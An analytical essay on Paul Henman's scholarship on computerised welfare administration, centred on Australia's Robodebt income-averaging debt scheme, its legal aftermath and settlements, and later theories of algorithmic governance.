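Citizenship becomes more conditional when people must behave in a certain way to keep a benefit, and more segmented when different groups of claimants have different duties. It becomes more individualised as rates and conditions multiply, so that two neighbours may have very different dealings with the state. It becomes more unequal if some people get worse terms or closer scrutiny than others. In *Digital social policy*, Henman adds that personalised services make it harder for people to appreciate how others experience the state. For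 example, someone who has never had to keep a job diary may see little reason to object to one. Henman also defends the value of universal provision alongside personalised services.

Edmiston (2017), in *Can we still talk about ‘social citizenship’?*, complains that researchers routinely accuse welfare reforms of damaging social rights without making clear what they mean. Henman's four adjectives are more specific, but each needs a baseline to compare against. Edmiston points out that, strictly speaking, any requirement for claiming a benefit makes it less of an inalienable right. By that standard, Australia's means-tested system never offered unconditional rights. "Unequal" is also ambiguous, because giving a job seeker extra training is unequal treatment but may make outcomes more equal.

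Almost all of Henman's own evidence comes from Australian welfare. He and Marston thought it reasonable to expect similar arrangements in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, but said there was too little comparative research to know whether the same was true of Scandinavia and continental Europe. Henman and Adler had earlier found that liberal welfare states put more emphasis on controlling staff and clients and on detecting fraud, which gave some reason to doubt that it was.

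Other research extends parts of the book's argument. *Unemployed citizen or 'at risk' client?* (2010) compares Australia with Denmark and argues that systems for classifying unemployed people are dividing them by risk in increasingly technocratic ways. In *Financialisation and Welfare Surveillance*, Bielefeld, Harb and Henne examine the surveillance of people who receive support through payment cards in Australia and Lebanon. For *Wither Social Citizenship?* (2017), Patrick followed a small group of people on out-of-work benefits in Britain over time. She noticed a trend towards what she calls "conditioning", in which people manage their own behaviour to meet the state's demands. Her study provides direct evidence of how benefit conditions affect people, but it is about welfare reform, not computing.

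These studies make Henman's claim plausible for people on working-age benefits in several countries, but they do not establish it for citizens in general. His work with Marston gives a reason to doubt that it applies to everyone. If homeowners and taxpayers largely escape close scrutiny, their citizenship may be no more conditional than before, even as the gap between them and benefit recipients has grown. A test of the broader claim would have to include services that people of all incomes use, such as schools and public hospitals.

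## How was the book received, and what did it anticipate?

Three academic journals reviewed *Governing Electronically* within about two years of publication. Miriam Lips (2011) wrote about it in *Information Polity*, Michael Horning in the *Journal of Information Policy* the same year, and Emily Keller in *Government Information Quarterly* in 2012.

Palgrave's page for the book carries two endorsements, though publishers choose these to help sell a book. One is by William Walters. The other is by Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute, who called the book important because "it recognizes that technologies really matter" in understanding government. Margetts was one of Dunleavy's co-authors on digital era governance, so she recommended the book despite holding a different view of where computers were taking the state.

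In 2013 Andrew Power used Henman's three dimensions of power, an early example of another scholar building on his work. Researchers now often call the subject the "digital welfare state", and the University of Queensland describes Henman as influential in it. In 2024 he published an introductory article on the field with Georgia van Toorn and Karen Soldatić. *An interface first welfare state*, a later editorial, cites their article when it says that research on the subject often focuses on back-office administration and decisions. The editorial turns instead to the websites and apps that claimants use. In 2003 Henman had made the opposite complaint, that people who talked about e-government noticed only the websites.

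### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, offers a test of Henman's ideas because he could not have known about it when he wrote the book. He examined it in *The computer says ‘DEBT’* (2017), while it was still running. Outsiders can rarely inspect such a system, so he worked from press reports, two official inquiries and his own long knowledge of Centrelink.

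The government wanted to find people who had reported less income to Centrelink than the tax office had on record. Software took a person's income from the tax office, spread it evenly over a period to get an assumed income for each fortnight, and compared this with what the person had told Centrelink. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, Centrelink sent a letter asking the person to go online and confirm or correct their income within 21 days. If they did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the software raised a debt. Centrelink deducted the money from their future benefits, or passed the debt to private collectors if they no longer received benefits. By the end of 2016, Centrelink was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

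The problem was that Australian law sets unemployment benefit by what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no income, but the tax office records income by the year.

In an invented example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. She earns nothing while on the benefit and reports this truthfully, so $500 is the right amount. The tax office records her income for the year as $26,000. The software divides this by 26 to get $1,000 a fortnight, which is $900 over the limit and would cut her benefit by $450. Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates an overpayment of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

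Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but they seldom move on and off unemployment benefits. People who do usually earn less while claiming than their yearly average, so the error tends to disadvantage them.

Henman found a second fault in how the software matched employers. A café worker might give Centrelink the café's trading name, while the tax office held the name of the company that owned it. The software could count these as two jobs and double the worker's recorded income.

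The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported in 2017 that the software worked correctly with appropriate data and used averages where data were missing. This supports the programming but hardly the scheme, because officials had chosen to use those averages, and the gaps were largest for people who had not answered the letter.

Robodebt is a clear example of Henman's argument about database fields, because an annual total contains no information about when someone was out of work.

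### Who had to prove what?

Normally a creditor has to show that a debt exists. Henman argues that Robodebt reversed this, because Centrelink asserted the debt and left the client to disprove it. Clients might need payslips from up to six years earlier, although Centrelink had advised keeping evidence of income for six months. Sometimes Centrelink already had the evidence on file but did not use it.

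Henman also says this reverses the principle of innocent until proven guilty. That principle fits Robodebt better than profiling, because Centrelink alleged that a particular person owed a particular sum. Centrelink also treated people who had not replied as uncooperative, and added a 10 per cent recovery charge that the law reserved for uncooperative clients. In the invented case, the charge would bring the total to $6,435.

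Some people had no chance to reply. By March 2017 the department had issued 217,403 notices, and it acknowledged sending more than 6,500 of them to out-of-date addresses. People who tried to object had to use a web page that was hard to follow and sometimes did not work. Managers told staff in offices and call centres to send these people back to the web page. According to a whistleblower, managers also told staff not to correct debts they suspected were wrong.

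Before Robodebt, officers had checked the results of data matching before the agency pursued anyone. As Henman pointed out, removing the officers made Centrelink something close to a system-level bureaucracy. It also made it possible to send 20,000 letters a week, which would have needed 400 officers doing nothing else if each could check ten cases a day. Henman's narrower test is whether a policy could have run without computers, and Robodebt probably could not have, at least in anything like that form.

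### What the Royal Commission found

The Australian government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, in August 2022. In its final report, published in July 2023, the Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

Henman's immunisation example left open whether computers affect the policies that officials think of. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) reproduces extracts from Robodebt documents that help answer this question. The idea for Robodebt came from employees of the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink and its computer systems. In late 2014 they took it to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy. Lawyers there were concerned that averaging might not be consistent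 with the law, and policy advisers warned that debts calculated that way might be wrong.

In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the changes to legislation it needed. By early March the version prepared for Cabinet said no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and falsely said income would be assessed the same way as before. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

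This supports Henman's view that policymaking and administration are hard to separate. The people who administered payments designed a policy around data they could already match, and their ministers adopted it. But the Commission also described the political climate, in which Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". That climate helps explain why the idea was welcome. Particular people removed the legal warning from the proposal, and neither the data nor the climate explains why they did so.

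Henman's emphasis seems to have moved in this direction. In a 2017 paper he already called Robodebt a "political actor" presented as technical efficiency, but he organised most of the paper around the algorithm. His 2025 article, listed by the University of Queensland, is titled *Robodebt cultures and useful idiots: why Robodebt was not a techno-failure*. By contrast, *Robodebt*, a socio-technical case study, treats the scheme as a failure of a public sector information system. The disagreement may be smaller than the labels suggest, because the case study defines the system to include its political sponsors, its users and the people it affected.

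The Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reports in its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* that two engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four did not engage in corrupt conduct. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, the two were public servants and Morrison was among the four.

### Compensation and the law since Robodebt

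Henman's 2017 figures covered less than half of the scheme's life. By the end, according to Beach, the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,070 each. It had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It had continued the scheme despite legal advice and many tribunal decisions that rejected averaging.

The government refunded or cancelled the debts, and a first class action settlement in 2021 added about $112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement, with another $475 million in compensation. Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement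 approved* that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it. After the litigation funder receives $35 million, the average payment will be around $3,500.

Claimants can choose a fixed payment of $1,750, or $1,000 if the government made no net gain from their debt and they can show that it harmed them. Those with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments after individual assessment from mid-2028.

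Changing the law has taken longer. The government accepted 56 of the Commission's recommendations, some only in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. One called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Australia had been authorising such decisions one Act at a time, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counts 46 provisions that do so. Only some of these provisions include safeguards.

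The existing rules do offer some protection. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, advises in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under an Act. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies will also have to give details of automated decision-making, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Automated Decision Making* (2025). Disclosure may help claimants find out that software was involved, but a sentence in a privacy policy would not have told them how Robodebt calculated their debts.

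On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, a federal MP, introduced a bill for a mandatory framework on automated decision-making. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, she complains that the framework the Commission recommended "still doesn't exist". *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article on her website, says the government was unlikely to support her bill because it was still consulting on one of its own. The Ombudsman has been investigating complaints about a tool that classifies older people for aged-care funding. Human assessors collect the information and the software determines the category, as iTnews explains in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

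### Later theories of algorithmic governance

Some of what Henman wrote about computers and power was not new in 2010. In 1980 Langdon Winner had asked whether artefacts have politics, in 1993 Clarke had described profiling, and in 2002 Bovens and Zouridis had explained how discretion moves to system designers. Followers of Foucault had supplied the general approach. Henman was more distinctive in applying these ideas to the content of social policy, especially the conditions that governments attach to benefits once their databases are connected.

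Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns, two scholars based in Belgium, developed Foucault's ideas differently in 2013 with the concept of "algorithmic governmentality". They argued that governments and companies could use correlations in large amounts of data to predict what people might do, and then change their surroundings before they did it. This would not require people to understand the process or change how they saw themselves. Henman's work on targeting had already covered government by prediction, but his risk groups were mostly recognisable, such as young people who had been unemployed for six months. Rouvroy and Berns were concerned with profiles made from small pieces of data that might not match any named group.

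Henman used their term in the title of a 2021 book chapter, but Robodebt fits the theory badly. It made no predictions, relied on simple division, and directly required people to account for themselves. Henman's older argument about database fields explains more of what went wrong.

In 2018 the legal scholar Karen Yeung offered a more exact way to compare systems of "algorithmic regulation". In her account, a system may apply a fixed or an adaptive standard, detect past breaches or predict future ones, and act automatically or advise a person. By these criteria, Robodebt applied a fixed standard, looked for past breaches and acted automatically, while the Job Seeker Classification Instrument was predictive. The distinctions matter for remedies, because a person can disprove a claim about last year's wages with a payslip but cannot disprove a forecast in the same way. Henman's three dimensions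 of power do not separate the two cases as clearly. But he also asks who chose the standard and why the problem seemed to need one, questions that come before Yeung's classification.

Philip Alston's account is the closest to Henman's in subject. As the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, Alston reported in 2019 that governments were using digital welfare systems to cut spending, watch claimants and punish them. Henman sent a submission to Alston's inquiry. Alston judged these systems by human rights law, which is a firmer standard than Henman's complaint that citizenship has become more conditional, but is less useful for explaining why an official with two databases might think of a policy that links them.

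### From written rules to AI

The systems Henman studied before 2010 mostly followed human-written rules, or used risk scores that analysts had built from surveys. In a machine-learning system, developers choose the data and the goal, and the software derives a pattern from the data. This complicates the idea that discretion passes to the programmer, who may be unable to explain why the system selected a particular claimant.

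It also weakens a remedy that Henman proposed in 2017. He wanted agencies to publish each algorithm's purpose and assumptions, along with clear documents such as flow charts and database specifications. This rule would have suited Robodebt very well, because a flow chart with a box marked "divide annual income by 26" might have alerted any welfare lawyer who read it. A flow chart of a learned model could show where the data came from and what happened to the result, but how the model reached that result would still be hard to explain. Services Australia has explored machine learning for fraud and debt work, but iTnews reported in *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases* that it was a "long, long way" from ready for use.

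Generative AI, which produces text or images, may shape an agency's files before the agency has decided whether to use it, because any worker with a browser can use ChatGPT. EDGE and Robodebt, by contrast, had reached staff through official projects. *AI is being used in social services* (2025), by Maitra, Sleep, Henman and Fay, describes a child protection worker in the state of Victoria who used ChatGPT to draft documents. The text referred to a doll that someone had used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy". The state's information commissioner then banned generative AI in child protection work.

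Henman still takes a broad view of which technologies matter. A 2025 submission he co-wrote for ADM+S calls for rules that go beyond administrative law and cover automated decisions whether or not they use AI. Including systems without AI is sensible after Robodebt, which a law aimed only at machine learning would have missed. The submission also calls for prevention and enforcement.

The larger change is in how he uses his criticism. In 2003 he objected to official definitions that assumed e-government would make government better. In a 2024 ADM+S submission, he and his co-authors urged the public sector to be an "exemplar" of safe AI and to demonstrate the technology's positive potential. The two positions are compatible, since one can hope for a result without building it into a definition, but the second gives researchers a more practical job. Henman is now working with community lawyers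 on a tool that could have helped many Robodebt recipients. It is meant to help the lawyers navigate the data that Centrelink holds on their clients.

He and his colleagues also published a *Trauma-Informed AI Assessment Toolkit* in 2026, following a 2024 report on designing services around users' varied experiences. The toolkit is for agencies that want to avoid harming clients. The ADM+S submission asks for enforcement as well, with good reason, because the officials who prepared the 2015 proposal left out a warning they had already received about averaging.
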